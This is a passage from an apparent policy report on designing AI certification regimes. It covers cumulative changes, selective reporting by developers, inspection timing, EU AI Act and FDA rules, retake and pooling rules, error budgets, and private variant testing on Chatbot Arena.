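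When a developer splits a large change into smaller ones, test scores may not show the risk that the changes create together. For example, a developer might add a tool that reads customers' accounts in March and one that sends payments in June. Each tool works well on its own tasks, but together they let a fraudster trick the system into emptying an account. A partial test should therefore cover the new part in combination with everything the developer has added since the last full test.

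The regime can also require a full test once changes add up, for example after every third partial test or once further training has used 1% as much computation as the original training. These thresholds are somewhat arbitrary and developers will plan around them, but they limit how far a system can drift between full tests. A developer who restores the exact certified version can prove it with a matching record of the weights and settings, and the count of changes can then return to zero.

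### When developers choose which results to report

Between full tests, the examiner depends partly on what the developer reports. The US system for allocating livers from deceased donors has a similar problem. Since 2002 it has ranked most patients by a score calculated from laboratory results, with sicker patients ranked higher. Transplant centres must renew the score every seven days for the sickest group, and every month, three months or year for the others. They may also send in new results earlier.

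*When to Request Evidence?* (Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez, 2026) describes an analysis of the system's administrative records, which found that centres promptly reported changes that raised a patient's priority but systematically delayed reporting those that lowered it until the end of the permitted period. Even if all the results were genuine, the ranking would still be wrong, because it would reflect increases in priority sooner than decreases. The analysis is a chapter of Muñoz-Rodríguez's 2021 dissertation, so it is not independent support for the theory he and Espitia build on it.

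*Gaming the Liver Transplant Market* (Snyder, 2010) provides separate evidence that transplant centres game the rules. It finds that centres competing with one another had overused intensive care to move their patients up the list. Their efforts seem to have cancelled out, with little sign that the wrong patients got livers. Gaming by AI developers would not cancel out, because a certificate has a fixed pass mark and any number of weak systems can get one.

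According to *Mitigating Information Asymmetry in Liver Allocation* (2017), daily updates would remove the information gap entirely but would be highly inconvenient for patients.

#### A model with two periods

Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez ask how a decision-maker should schedule tests when the other side can withhold results. In certification terms, a system either meets the requirement or does not in each of two periods, and this state stays the same across periods with probability ρ > 1/2. A test reveals the state exactly but costs both the developer and the examiner money. Without a test, the developer still gets proof of the state with probability π, perhaps because a customer audits the system.

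The developer can hide a result but cannot forge one. At the end of the second period, the examiner decides whether to renew the certificate. The examiner wants to renew it only if the system meets the requirement at that moment, while the developer always wants it renewed. The examiner commits to its rules in advance and cannot use fines or payments.

Suppose the system has an 80% chance of qualifying in the first period, ρ is 0.8, and π is 0.2. Renewal is worth $100 million to the developer, and a correct decision is worth the same to the examiner. Each test costs each of them $20 million.

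If the developer were honest, the examiner would skip the first test, since its result might be out of date by the time of the decision. It would request a second-period test only if it had received no result. Without a result, the system has a 68% chance of qualifying, and a test is worth about $26 million to the examiner. After a first-period result, good or bad, the examiner is already 80% sure of the answer and a test is worth only $16 million, so the schedule depends only on whether a result arrived.

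A developer can exploit that by testing its system privately in the first period. If the system passes, the developer reports the result, the examiner doesn't ask for another test, and the developer keeps the certificate even if the system gets worse. If the system fails, the developer says nothing and ignores the later request, so it loses the renewal unless it happens to get proof that the system has recovered. This earns the developer $60.8 million on average, compared with $54.6 million if it waits for the examiner's request. The examiner renews an inadequate system 16% of the time.

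More generally, when the cost of testing is moderate for both sides, the early test pays if

c/(1 − π) < (1 − ρ)[μ − (1 − μ)(1 − π)]/π,

where c is the cost of a test to the developer as a share of the renewal's value, and μ is the system's initial chance of qualifying. In the example, the left side is 0.25 and the right side is 0.64.

Under the best policy here, the examiner requests a second-period test after a reported pass or silence, but not after a reported fail, and renews only if it sees a pass from the second period. An early pass no longer excuses the developer from the later test, so testing early brings in only $28.8 million on average, compared with $48.2 million for waiting. The examiner no longer renews any inadequate systems. It requests slightly less than one test per renewal on average, which is no more testing than under the exploited schedule.

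Checking more often after a favourable result goes against the common practice of rewarding good results with fewer checks. The liver system already does this to some extent, since the patients with the highest priority have to renew their scores most often. Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez suggest going further and shortening the interval after any result that raises a patient's priority. In a dangerous-capability regime, a low score favours the developer, so the examiner should ask for more evidence after a low score than after a high one. The extra evidence also gives the examiner another chance to find an ability that weak elicitation missed.

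#### How far the model applies

The policy is best only for some testing costs. If tests are cheap enough for the examiner, it should request one in the second period whatever the developer has reported. Many automated competence tests are probably that cheap. If tests are expensive for the examiner and private early tests are not worth their cost to the developer, the examiner may do better to renew the certificate automatically after a first-period pass.

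The model also assumes two periods, a yes-or-no state, tests with no errors and a decision date that everyone knows. A real test of 100 tasks can produce a lucky pass, which makes selective reporting more profitable than it is in the model. The developer in the model cannot influence whether its system qualifies, but a real developer can, because it decides which updates to release. A developer with a bad early result does equally well in the model whether it reports or hides the result. Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez assume that it reports, but a company worried about its reputation would probably hide the result.

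A regime can borrow the main idea without relying on the exact policy. An early good result should not postpone the next required test, and the examiner should treat a failure to provide a requested result as a failed test.

### Random inspections and periodic reviews

*Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) focuses on the developer's influence over its own system. In its model, a firm's quality is high or low and can change randomly, more often for the better if the firm makes an effort. The public learns the true quality only when a regulator inspects, and the firm earns more when its reputation is better. The regulator wants the firm to always make full effort. Inspections cost the regulator money, but it may value the information they produce as well as their effect on the firm.

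An improvement made today helps the firm only if it lasts until the next inspection. The firm therefore makes a full effort as long as the average value of e^(−(r+λ)T) never falls below q = k(r + λ)/λ. Here T is the time until the next inspection, r is the interest rate, λ is the rate at which quality can change, and k is the cost of effort.

Suppose quality can change once a year on average, the interest rate is 10% and q is 0.5. If inspections come on fixed dates, they have to be at most 7.6 months apart, because a longer gap would tempt the firm to reduce its effort right after each one. If an inspection is equally likely at any moment, one every 11 months on average is enough. Fixed dates require more inspections because they make the firm's incentive stronger than necessary just before each one, while random inspections keep it constant.

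With random timing, an inspector may arrive a week after the last visit, when a regulator that wants information has little new to learn. Varas and colleagues show that the best policy therefore starts with a break from inspections. After the break, the regulator inspects either every firm or only some, moving the rest into a pool for random inspection. With the figures above and a three-month break, it would inspect about 32% of firms at the end of the break and the others at random, at the same average rate as before.

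Purely random inspections are best when the regulator cares only about getting firms to maintain quality. Fixed dates tend to be best when the regulator mainly wants information and firms have their own good reasons to maintain quality. Varas and colleagues give restaurant hygiene as an example of the first case and aircraft checks as an example of the second.

A certified AI system may need both random checks and reviews on fixed dates. Random checks suit a rule that requires internal monitoring, because a developer can turn the monitoring off and on in a day. But the developer, like the certifier, would usually want to know if customers' requests have gradually changed since the test, so a review on a fixed date is enough for that.

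Ball and Knoepfle (2023), in *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?*, model an agent whose work can speed up a breakthrough or delay a breakdown. They find that random inspections are best if the work mainly delays breakdowns, and periodic ones if it mainly speeds up breakthroughs. Maintaining safeguards delays breakdowns, which is another reason to inspect them at random times.

By contrast, *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) finds that fixed intervals work best when the regulator also wants the firm to report its own violations. In its model, the regulator suspends inspections while the firm admits that it is not complying. This matters for any regime that relies on notices, because the examiner wants developers to report problems voluntarily as well as behave well. These models all assume that inspections never give the wrong answer, so a designer should not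 take exact intervals from them. A reasonable compromise is to review the whole system on fixed dates, and to check safeguards and look for unreported changes at random times.

### Existing rules on expiry and change

The EU's AI Act uses all three ways of ending a certificate. It limits how long certificates from approved outside examiners, which it calls notified bodies, can last. According to the European Commission's *Article 44*, the limit is five years for AI covered by Annex I, which concerns products such as medical devices, and four years for the uses listed in Annex III, such as biometric identification. The provider can request an extension of the same length, but this requires a new assessment. Most Annex III uses need no certificate because the Act lets providers assess their own systems.

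Article 44 also requires a notified body to suspend, withdraw or restrict a certificate if it finds that the system no longer meets the requirements, unless the provider fixes the problem in time.

Article 43 requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or its intended purpose. If a notified body issued a certificate for the system's technical documentation, the provider must tell it about such changes in advance. The notified body then decides whether the change needs a new assessment or just a supplement to the certificate. The notified body is the right party to decide this, but the definition refers to "a change" and doesn't specify how to treat a series of small ones.

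The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, did not change the certificate periods or the rule on substantial modification. It replaced only the third paragraph of Article 43, under which AI in many regulated products goes through the product's usual assessment. Its larger effect was to delay the high-risk obligations, by 16 months to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and by 12 months to 2 August 2028 for Annex I products, according to euaiact.com's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The European Union cites, among other reasons, delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national assessment frameworks.

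Four or five years is a long time for a system whose users and attackers keep changing. With the 2% monthly risk assumed earlier, most certified systems would no longer qualify by the end of the fourth year. The Act supplements the expiry date with periodic audits by notified bodies and a requirement that providers monitor their systems in use. But the Commission has until September 2027 to publish guidance on the monitoring plans, so nobody can yet judge how well the monitoring will detect problems.

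The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise planned changes to medical AI in advance. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell a device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make, how it will develop and test each one, and their risks and benefits. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Any change outside the plan is subject to the usual rules and may need a new application. Congress gave the FDA explicit authority for such plans in December 2022, and the agency issued final guidance on them for AI software two years later.

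For example, a company that sells software for detecting tumours in scans might plan to retrain it on images from new hospitals. The plan could require each new version to find at least as many tumours as the authorised one on a separate set of scans, with no more false alarms. If a version falls short, the company cannot release it under the plan.

The AI Act has a narrower version of this idea. If a system keeps learning after release, changes the provider specified at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

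Change plans suit competence certificates well because a customer-service developer that retrains every month would otherwise face twelve full tests a year. In its guidance, the FDA also asks manufacturers to consider the combined effect of all planned changes, which partly addresses the splitting problem. But the manufacturer usually runs the tests on each new version itself, which is the weak point. An AI regime could keep the plan but have the examiner hold the test tasks. It should also limit how many candidate versions a developer may try.

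Plans are much less suitable for dangerous capabilities, because a developer can say in advance that it will retrain a model on new code without knowing which hacking abilities the model will gain from it.

### Can a certificate keep up with a changing system?

Nguyen and colleagues argue that certification at a single point in time fails for systems that change between measurements. They advise regulators to certify the developer's processes and continuous monitoring instead of a model's score on a particular benchmark. They also want any standards body to state plainly that confidence in its early evaluations is only provisional.

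The objection is strongest against a certificate that covers a product without specifying a version. It is weaker if the certificate covers a frozen version and ends when that version changes, but then a developer that updates its system every week would rarely hold a valid certificate. Certifying only the processes avoids that problem, but a buyer still needs to know whether the current version can do the job.

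Under live certification, a developer first passes a full test. As the system changes, the certificate stays valid only while regular checks support it. A public register shows whether the certificate is valid, under review or suspended.

Suppose the examiner gives the system 100 fresh customer-service tasks every week and suspends the certificate whenever the score drops below 90. The strong system has a 1.1% chance of scoring below 90 in any one week, so it has about a 45% chance of having its certificate suspended at least once a year through bad luck.

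Under a better rule, the examiner responds to a weekly score below 90 by running 400 more tasks, and suspends the certificate only if the system succeeds on fewer than 360 of them. The strong system will then almost never lose its certificate. If an update lowers the success rate to 85%, the examiner has about a 90% chance of detecting the decline in the first week. A decline to 89% will take longer to detect, so the regime still needs the cumulative-change rule and an occasional longer test.

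This works because the examiner can test customer service with little effort, using ordinary requests. Dangerous-capability tests take too much skilled work to repeat every week. If the developer plans to publish the weights, the examiner has to be confident before release, because suspending a live certificate afterward would not recall them.

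## Writing the rules for retakes

A developer whose system fails a test or loses its certificate will usually want to try again. The regime's designer has to decide how many attempts to allow, what the developer must do before each one, and how to combine the scores into one decision.

### How luck adds up

The weak system in the running example succeeds on 85% of tasks and passes a 100-task test about 10% of the time. If its developer may retake the test with fresh tasks and needs only one pass, the chance of passing at least once in n independent attempts is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, or about 41% for five attempts and 65% for ten. With no limit on retakes, the system will eventually pass without improving.

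Retakes also increase the share of certificates held by weak systems. Suppose 100 weak and 100 strong systems take the test. About 10 weak and 99 strong ones pass, so roughly 9% of the certificates are false passes. The remaining 90 weak systems and one strong system then retake the test without being changed, and about nine of the weak ones and the strong one pass. About nine in ten of the second-round certificates are false passes, even though the test was just as hard.

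People show a milder version of this pattern. *Retest Effects in Operational Selection Settings* (2005) found that examinees who passed on their first attempt later did better academically than those who passed with the same score on their second.

The calculation assumes that each attempt uses fresh tasks. Retaking the same tasks with the same weights raises the chance of passing by much less. Suppose that, of the 100 tasks in the first test, the weak system always solves 80, always fails 10 and has an even chance on each of the other 10. It averages 85, but to score 90 it must solve all ten uncertain tasks, which happens once in 1,024 attempts. Five attempts at the same tasks give it a 0.5% chance of passing, compared with 41% on fresh tasks, because a new draw can replace tasks it always fails with tasks it always solves.

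Repeating the same tasks is a poor basis for a retake. A strong system that failed because of an unlucky draw of tasks would probably fail them again. A developer that has changed the weights since the first run may also have trained the system on those tasks. Repeating a test exactly is mainly useful for finding out whether a technical fault spoiled the first run.

### Why allow retakes at all

If only one attempt is allowed, systems that qualify by a small margin will sometimes fail. A system with a true success rate of 92% meets the requirement but fails the test 18% of the time. Allowing a second attempt cuts the failure rate to 3%.

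Developers may also fix what was wrong. Suppose a fifth of the 90 weak systems that failed improve to 95% before the second round. About 18 improved systems then pass, along with seven unimproved ones and the strong system that failed the first round by bad luck. Just over a quarter of the second-round certificates are false passes, compared with nine in ten when nobody improved. How generous a regime should be with retakes therefore depends largely on how often developers improve their systems between attempts.

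The best evidence on human retakes comes from British medicine. In *Resitting a high-stakes postgraduate medical examination on multiple occasions*, McManus and Ludka (2012) studied a three-part examination for hospital physicians that has had no attempt limit since 1999. One candidate took the first part 26 times. They fitted a growth curve to each candidate's scores to separate real improvement from luck, and found that candidates were still improving up to the tenth attempt at the first part, the fourth at the second part and the sixth at the clinical part. The gains got smaller with each attempt, and candidates levelled off at different scores, so anyone who levelled off below the pass mark could pass only by luck.

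McManus and Ludka conclude that their results give little support to a fixed limit on attempts, but they also find unlimited attempts hard to justify because luck plays a larger part as attempts accumulate. They suggest working out how the pass mark should rise with each attempt. Some of the improvement they measured may come from candidates recognising questions, since about 30% of the questions in each sitting of the written parts had appeared in earlier sittings.

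People also gain from familiarity with a test. *Retesting in selection* (Hausknecht, Halpert and colleagues, 2007) combined studies of cognitive ability tests, which a quarter to a half of applicants in some settings take more than once. The average gain would lift a person from the 50th percentile to about the 60th, and it was larger when people retook the identical form than when they took an alternate one. *Retaking Ability Tests in a Selection Setting* (Hausknecht, Trevor and Farr, 2002), a field study of 4,726 police applicants who retook identical tests, found significant gains on both the second and the third attempt. A later meta-analysis covering 153,185 people (Scharfen, 2018) found no further gains after the third.

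The preference for alternate forms carries over to AI, but these numbers don't. A frozen system retains nothing from its last attempt, so it gets no practice. But its developer can use what it learned from that attempt to rewrite the system's instructions to suit the format or train it on similar tasks, which could produce a much larger gain than a person gets from practice.

### Which score counts

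The table shows what happens to the two systems over five attempts of 100 fresh tasks each. The pass mark is 90% except in the last row.

| Rule | Weak system passes | Strong system fails |
|---|---|---|
| The best score counts | 41% | Almost never |
| The latest score counts, and the developer chooses when to stop | 41% | Almost never |
| The latest score counts, and all five attempts are compulsory | 10% | 1.1% |
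| All 500 tasks are pooled, and all five attempts are compulsory | 0.07% | Almost never |
| All tasks so far are pooled, and the developer may stop at a pass | 11% | Almost never |
| The best score counts, with a pass mark of 93 | 6% | 0.003% |

Counting the latest score is no stricter than counting the best if the developer can stop as soon as it passes. The latest score is still the right one to use when the system has really changed, because earlier scores describe the old system. In *Retest Effects in Operational Selection Settings*, second scores on a knowledge test predicted later performance better than first scores did.

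Averaging the scores and pooling the tasks give the same result when every attempt has the same number of tasks, but can give very different results otherwise. If a system scores 86 out of 100 and then 19 out of 20 on a short retake, the two percentages average 90.5%, which is a pass, but the pooled score is 105 out of 120, or 87.5%. The weak system would get at least 19 out of 20 about 18% of the time, so under an averaging rule its developer would ask for short retakes. Pooling removes that advantage by giving each task equal weight.

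Pooling makes the best use of the evidence about an unchanged system, but developers can still stop as soon as they pass. A developer whose system passes by luck on the first 100 tasks will stop there, so the later tasks that would have revealed its weakness never enter the pool. The weak system keeps its original 10% chance of passing and gains a little more with each later attempt. The effect is larger for systems near the requirement. A system with a true success rate of 89% has a 58% chance of passing within three pooled attempts, compared with 33% on a single test of 300 tasks.

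The examiner can correct for this by keeping the running e-value described earlier and issuing the certificate once it reaches 10. An unchanged system with a true success rate of 90% or less then has at most a 10% chance of ever passing, however many attempts it makes. The developer needs 96 successes in the first 100 tasks, 189 in the first 200 or 467 in the first 500. This rule also delays certification for good systems. The strong system passes on its first attempt only 44% of the time, but passes within five attempts more than 95% of the time.

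### Spending an error budget

A simpler method is to set the total risk of a false pass that the regime will accept across all attempts, then divide it among them. If the limit is 10% over five equally difficult attempts, the chance a of a false pass on each attempt must satisfy 1 − (1 − a)⁵ = 0.10, so a is about 2.1%.

With 100 tasks and a pass mark of 92, the weak system passes 2.7% of the time, which is slightly too often. The mark therefore has to be 93, which gives the weak system a 1.2% chance of passing per attempt and a 6% chance over all five. The strong system then fails its first attempt 13% of the time instead of 1.1%. It will nearly always pass soon afterwards, but about one good product in eight reaches the market late.

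An equal division penalises first attempts for retakes that most good systems never need. The designer can instead spend most of the budget at the start:

| Attempt | Pass mark | Weak system passes this attempt | Strong system fails this attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 91 | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| Second | 92 | 2.7% | 6.3% |
| Third | 93 | 1.2% | 13% |
| Fourth | 94 | 0.5% | 23% |
| Fifth | 96 | 0.04% | 56% |

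The chances of a false pass on each attempt add up to just under 10%, and the overall chance can't exceed that sum even if the attempts are not independent. This is one way to carry out McManus and Ludka's suggestion of a rising pass mark. A regime could even allow unlimited attempts if each one used up half of what remained of the 10%, since the total would never exceed 10%.

Raising the pass mark with each attempt is unfair to developers that improve their systems between attempts. A developer that has improved its system to 95% by the fourth attempt must meet a higher mark than a competitor with an equally good system on its first.

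Longer retakes avoid most of that. Suppose the first attempt has 100 tasks and every retake has 400, all with a pass mark of 90%. The weak system passes each retake only 0.2% of the time, so four retakes raise its total chance of passing from about 10% to 10.7%. The strong system almost never fails a retake. Requiring longer retakes seems the best rule for a test that software can grade cheaply, and the developer can reasonably pay for the extra tasks.

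The rules also have to specify whether the budget applies to each version of a system or to the whole product. If each new version starts with a full budget, a developer can alter a few weights and begin again. Pooling all results regardless of version would prevent this, but old failures would then count for years against a developer that has fixed its system. A sensible compromise is to pool results within each version and have all versions of a product share one budget that renews after a fixed period, such as a year.

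### Limits, waiting periods and fees

Doctors who want to practise in the United States take the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), which has several Steps. USMLE limits candidates to four attempts at each Step, for applications submitted from 1 July 2021. Its governing committee wanted to protect the integrity of the examination and move closer to the limits most state medical boards already imposed. The committee also saw evidence that candidates with more than four attempts rarely complete the examinations, enter training and receive a licence.

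That evidence shows that the limit excludes few people who would have become doctors. It also suggests that the limit keeps out few unsuitable doctors, since most of the people it affects would not have been licensed anyway. D'Eon and Kleinheksel (2022) object in *The Sky Should Be the Limit* that the limit will not reduce disciplinary actions among graduates of American and Canadian medical schools.

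With four attempts at an unchanged pass mark, the weak AI system would still pass 34% of the time. A limit of four attempts also makes less sense for a company than for a person. A lifetime limit would bar a developer from the market because of systems it abandoned years ago, while a limit for each version would barely restrict developers because new versions cost so little to make.

Waiting periods limit how quickly attempts accumulate. USMLE allows no more than three attempts at the same examination in 12 months, and the fourth must come at least a year after the first and six months after the most recent. If the weak system's developer could retake the test every week, it would almost certainly pass within a year. If it has to wait three months between attempts, it gets four in the first year and a 34% chance of passing. Waiting doesn't make each attempt more accurate, and an unlucky developer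 with a good system has to wait just as long. A short wait tied to real work on the system, such as diagnosing the failure, is easier to defend than a long fixed one.

Retakes also make a flat fee less of a deterrent. In the earlier example of a $500 million market, the weak system's developer could expect a profit of $45 million from one attempt. With up to five attempts, it could expect more than $180 million, even after paying the $5 million fee for each attempt.

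A deposit that the developer gets back if its system passes would separate the two systems better. Suppose each retake requires a deposit of $60 million on top of the fee. The weak system's developer has a 10% chance of gaining $500 million and a 90% chance of losing $60 million, so after the fee it expects to lose about $9 million and has no reason to try. The strong system's developer loses the deposit only 1.1% of the time, which costs it less than $1 million on average. But many small companies could not raise the money, so the regime would have to accept insurance or a bond instead.

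### Evidence of a real change

Before a retake, the developer should submit a new frozen version and explain what it changed and why that should help. The examiner can check this by running the old and new versions on the same fresh tasks, a comparison that is impossible with people.

Rerunning the old version matters because its failing score may include some bad luck. Suppose the weak system averages 85% but scored 82% on its failed attempt. An unchanged copy would average 85% on the retake, so comparing it with the old score would show a false improvement of three points. If the old and new versions both run on the same 400 tasks, a real rise from 85% to 95% would stand out clearly.

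Requiring proof of change before every retake would be unfair to the developer of a strong system that failed by chance and has nothing to fix. That developer should be able to choose a longer retake of the same version with the results pooled, which favours systems that really are good.

Each retake also needs enough new material. *When another assessment attempt is bad for progress* points out that candidates who retake an examination drawn from a question bank are increasingly likely to see repeated questions. If each attempt draws 100 tasks at random from a bank of 1,000, about 34% of the tasks in the fifth attempt will have appeared in an earlier one. After each attempt, the examiner should remove the used tasks from the bank for that developer. Developers can also learn from their scores, and fresh tasks only partly solve that problem.

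### When a failed result may be thrown out

A developer can get an extra attempt by persuading the examiner not to count a failed one. The pharmaceutical industry has long dealt with this problem. Manufacturers test samples from each batch of a drug before selling it, and a result outside the permitted range may mean the batch is bad or the laboratory made a mistake.

When a sample failed a chemical test and Barr Laboratories, an American maker of generic drugs, found no laboratory error, two more analysts retested it. If both retests passed and the average of all three results was within the permitted range, Barr released the batch. With a range of 90 to 110, Barr would have released a batch with results of 89, 91 and 91.

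Judge Wolin (1993), in *United States v. Barr Laboratories, Inc.*, rejected this rule. He held that a company cannot retest indefinitely and must decide in advance when it will stop and judge the batch. Relying on an inspector's testimony, he also wrote that three passes out of four or five out of six would not be enough to outweigh a failure, "but possibly 7 of 8".

Suppose a bad batch has an even chance of passing each independent retest. It will pass two in a row 25% of the time, five in a row 3% of the time, and seven in a row 0.8% of the time. Two passing retests are therefore weak evidence that the first result was a mistake.

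In one case, one of the first ten tablets tested from a batch of aspirin and codeine contained far too little codeine. Barr tested 50 more, found them all within range, and released the batch. Wolin ordered a recall because nothing suggested that the first ten tablets were unrepresentative. In all, he ordered the recall of 12 of the 15 batches the government had challenged, but he rejected as extreme its position that a single unexplained failure should always condemn a batch, even one in a million tablets.

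BioPharm International, a trade magazine, calls the judgment's conclusions peculiar and argues that they turned a minor quality-control problem into a major one. But it agrees that the worst abuse is to keep testing until a sample passes and then accept the batch on that one result.

The FDA's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022) calls this practice "testing into compliance". Under the guidance, which is not binding, companies should set the maximum number of retests in advance and not change it after seeing the results. A company may invalidate a failed result only if it has documented an event that could reasonably have caused it. Otherwise it has to report every result and consider them all in deciding whether to release the batch.

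The guidance also gives examples of how an average can mislead. Results of 89, 90 and 91 average 90, which is within the range, but the two retests tend to confirm that the batch is weak. Results of 80, 85 and 105 also average 90 but suggest that the measurements are unreliable. But if a first result of 89.5 is followed by seven results close to 99, and a thorough investigation finds nothing wrong with production, the company might reasonably release the batch.

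An AI examiner faces the same choice when the harness crashes, an answer key is wrong or a tool stops responding. Small faults like these are common, and a developer will look for them only after a failure. If half of all runs contain a fault serious enough to justify a new attempt, and the developer complains only when its system fails, the weak system's chance of passing rises from 10% to about 14%.

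The FDA guidance tells analysts not to complete a test they already expect to invalidate just to see the result. A certification regime can follow that example by having someone who hasn't seen the score decide whether a fault spoiled the run. If a fault is discovered later, the examiner should correct it for every system that took that test version, including those that passed.

In drug testing, a chemist who retests a well-mixed sample expects nearly the same result each time, so a large discrepancy needs an explanation. An AI system, however, may score 88 on one set of tasks and 92 on another purely by chance. An examiner should therefore accept that many failures will have no identifiable cause, and count them anyway.

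### A history that stays with the system

All of these rules require a complete register of official attempts. Each entry should list the system's digital fingerprint, the test version, the date, the examiner, the score and, if the examiner cancelled the attempt, the reason.

Incomplete attempts need to count too. Otherwise, a developer that sees its system doing badly halfway through would withdraw to avoid a recorded failure. ECFMG, which handles USMLE applications from graduates of foreign medical schools, counts incomplete attempts towards the limit of four. It also counts attempts at an examination that USMLE no longer offers, so a candidate's count doesn't reset when the test changes.

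Unlike a person retaking an exam, an AI system can get a new name and new weights overnight. A file fingerprint proves that two files are identical, but not that one model descends from another. Developers should therefore have to declare which earlier models a submission is based on, and every name under which the submission or those models have been tested, including by other examiners. At the higher assurance levels, auditors can check these declarations against training records. A product's failed attempts should stay on its record if another company buys it.

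The Barr case also produced a model for reporting. According to the Pink Sheet, a trade publication, a later court order required Barr to report failed results on each product it reintroduced, for two years after the FDA approved that product's validation. Barr could exclude only results it could clearly document as laboratory error, so it had to report a failure even if it never found the cause. Each report was due three working days after Barr determined the cause or 30 days after the first result, whichever came earlier.

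An AI register could use the same exception and a similar deadline. It would still miss tests that developers never disclose.

The certificate should show the number of attempts and the rule for combining them. A buyer could then distinguish a system that passed a 400-task retake from one that passed its fifth 100-task test with the pass mark unchanged.

### Retesting for dangerous capabilities

On a dangerous-capability test, a retake can offset a high score. The model from the earlier example breaks into a network in only one run out of five, so even after it has succeeded once, there is a 33% chance that its next five runs will all fail. Those failures would show that the model is unreliable, not that it lacks the ability, but the restrictions could still be lifted under a rule that uses the average or latest score.

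One credible high result should therefore stand, whatever the later results. How to judge credibility depends on the test. If the examiner can confirm from the logs that the model broke into the network without leaked answers or a fault in the test, no repeat is needed. If the result is a multiple-choice score slightly above the limit, it could well be due to luck, and the single repeat with fresh tasks suggested earlier is reasonable. The examiner should decide on that repeat in advance and keep the restrictions in place until it is finished.

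A low score on an AI capability evaluation should not rule out further testing. USMLE doesn't normally let candidates retake a Step they have passed, which is sensible for a competence test. If a low score ended an AI evaluation in the same way, examiners couldn't test the model again after someone discovered a better way to draw out the ability.

Developers often respond to a high score by adding safeguards or training the model to refuse. A test after such a change examines a different system, so the register should list its result alongside the first one. If the developer only added filters, the original score still describes the weights a thief would get. If the developer retrained the model, the examiner needs to try to restore the capability before concluding that it is gone.

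A developer who repeatedly changes a system and has it tested again can eventually pass by luck. Suppose the examiner's test detects a dangerous ability 90% of the time, and the developer submits five versions with changes that have no real effect. The chance that at least one passes is 41%, the same as for the weak customer-service system. The regime should treat each of these submissions as a retake, with a limited error budget and more thorough elicitation every time.

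## Dealing with private trial runs and leaked feedback

A register of official attempts leaves out private trial runs, which are tests whose results the developer sees but doesn't have to disclose. Every developer needs some of these runs to find out whether its system works. But a developer can also try many variants and submit the one that scored best by chance, or use what it learns from each run to fit its system to the test's particular tasks.

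### How picking the best inflates a score

Suppose the developer of the weak customer-service system makes ten variants with slightly different instructions, each of which would succeed on 85% of the tasks in the full bank. The developer tests each variant on 100 tasks. If the ten scores are independent, the highest averages about 90%, although no variant is better than the others.

A lucky trial score can lead to a false pass if it becomes the official score or if the official test reuses the same tasks. The developer then has a 65% chance of a pass, the same as with ten retakes. If the examiner instead draws 100 fresh tasks for the chosen variant, its chance of passing returns to 10%, the same as without the trials.

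When the variants really differ, trial runs also help the developer find the best one, which benefits customers. But the winner's trial score will usually overstate how good it is. Similarly, the variant with the lowest score on a dangerous-capability test may be a capable one that scored low by chance.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

The best-documented case comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard on which users type a prompt, see two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. The operator, LMArena, turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each model's strength based on the opponents it beat and how strong they were. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of the votes between them, and one that leads by 10 points should win about 51%.

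*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that some developers tested several unreleased model variants at once under code names and published only the score of the one they chose. From a sample of contests collected between January and March 2025, it attributed 27 such variants to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and ten to Google. Meta had another 16 on Arena's separate leaderboard for images, for a total of 43. The paper found no such variants from academic laboratories.

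To measure the benefit, they ran the same kind of trial themselves. They submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. They then submitted two different versions of a larger model, both candidates for release, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

The researchers disclose that several of them work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and that they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in few contests.

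LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies' scores had overlapping confidence intervals, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is correct, because with margins of error of about 20 points, two identical copies would differ by about 12 points on average. But a developer that can discard the lower score benefits from this noise. The second experiment is weaker evidence of the effect of luck, because some of its 38-point gap may reflect a real difference between the versions.

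The two sides also disagree about how much a developer can gain. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. LMArena objects that the result depends on the assumed spread of the variants' scores, and estimates a gain of about 11 points from 50 variants with 3,000 votes. That seems to be the right order of magnitude for luck alone. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, and the highest of 50 independent errors of that size averages about 14. The variants in the paper's simulation also differ in true strength, so part of the simulated gain comes from finding a better model.

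According to LMArena, the bias disappears as new votes arrive. If LMArena counts old and new votes equally, an 11-point bias falls to 5.5 points after 3,000 new votes and to about 2.8 after 9,000. Scoring the released model only on votes cast after the developer chose it would remove the bias at once. A certifier needs that stricter rule because the developer can start selling the model on the day it passes.

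### What the operator changed

LMArena announced one change before the study came out. In April, Willison (2025) quoted its statement that Meta's Llama 4 entry was a version customised to win human votes, and that Meta should have made this clearer. That version's ranking had helped to advertise a release that included a different version.

In its reply to the study, LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the score as "provisional" until it had 2,000 fresh votes. The policy that LMArena (2025) adopted by September similarly marks any model tested before release as "preliminary", but does not specify how many fresh votes are enough. It also allows all developers to test multiple variants.

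In April 2026 the operator, which had by then shortened its name to Arena, issued stricter rules for released models. Under *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, nobody can stop the test of a public model once it has begun, and Arena will publish the score. A developer that wants a public score shortly before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the score.

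The latest version of Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, leaves the main loophole open for unreleased models, because developers can still test several anonymous variants, withdraw them and receive the results privately. Singh, Nan and colleagues had recommended permanently publishing every variant's score and limiting each developer to a stated number of variants at a time, such as three.

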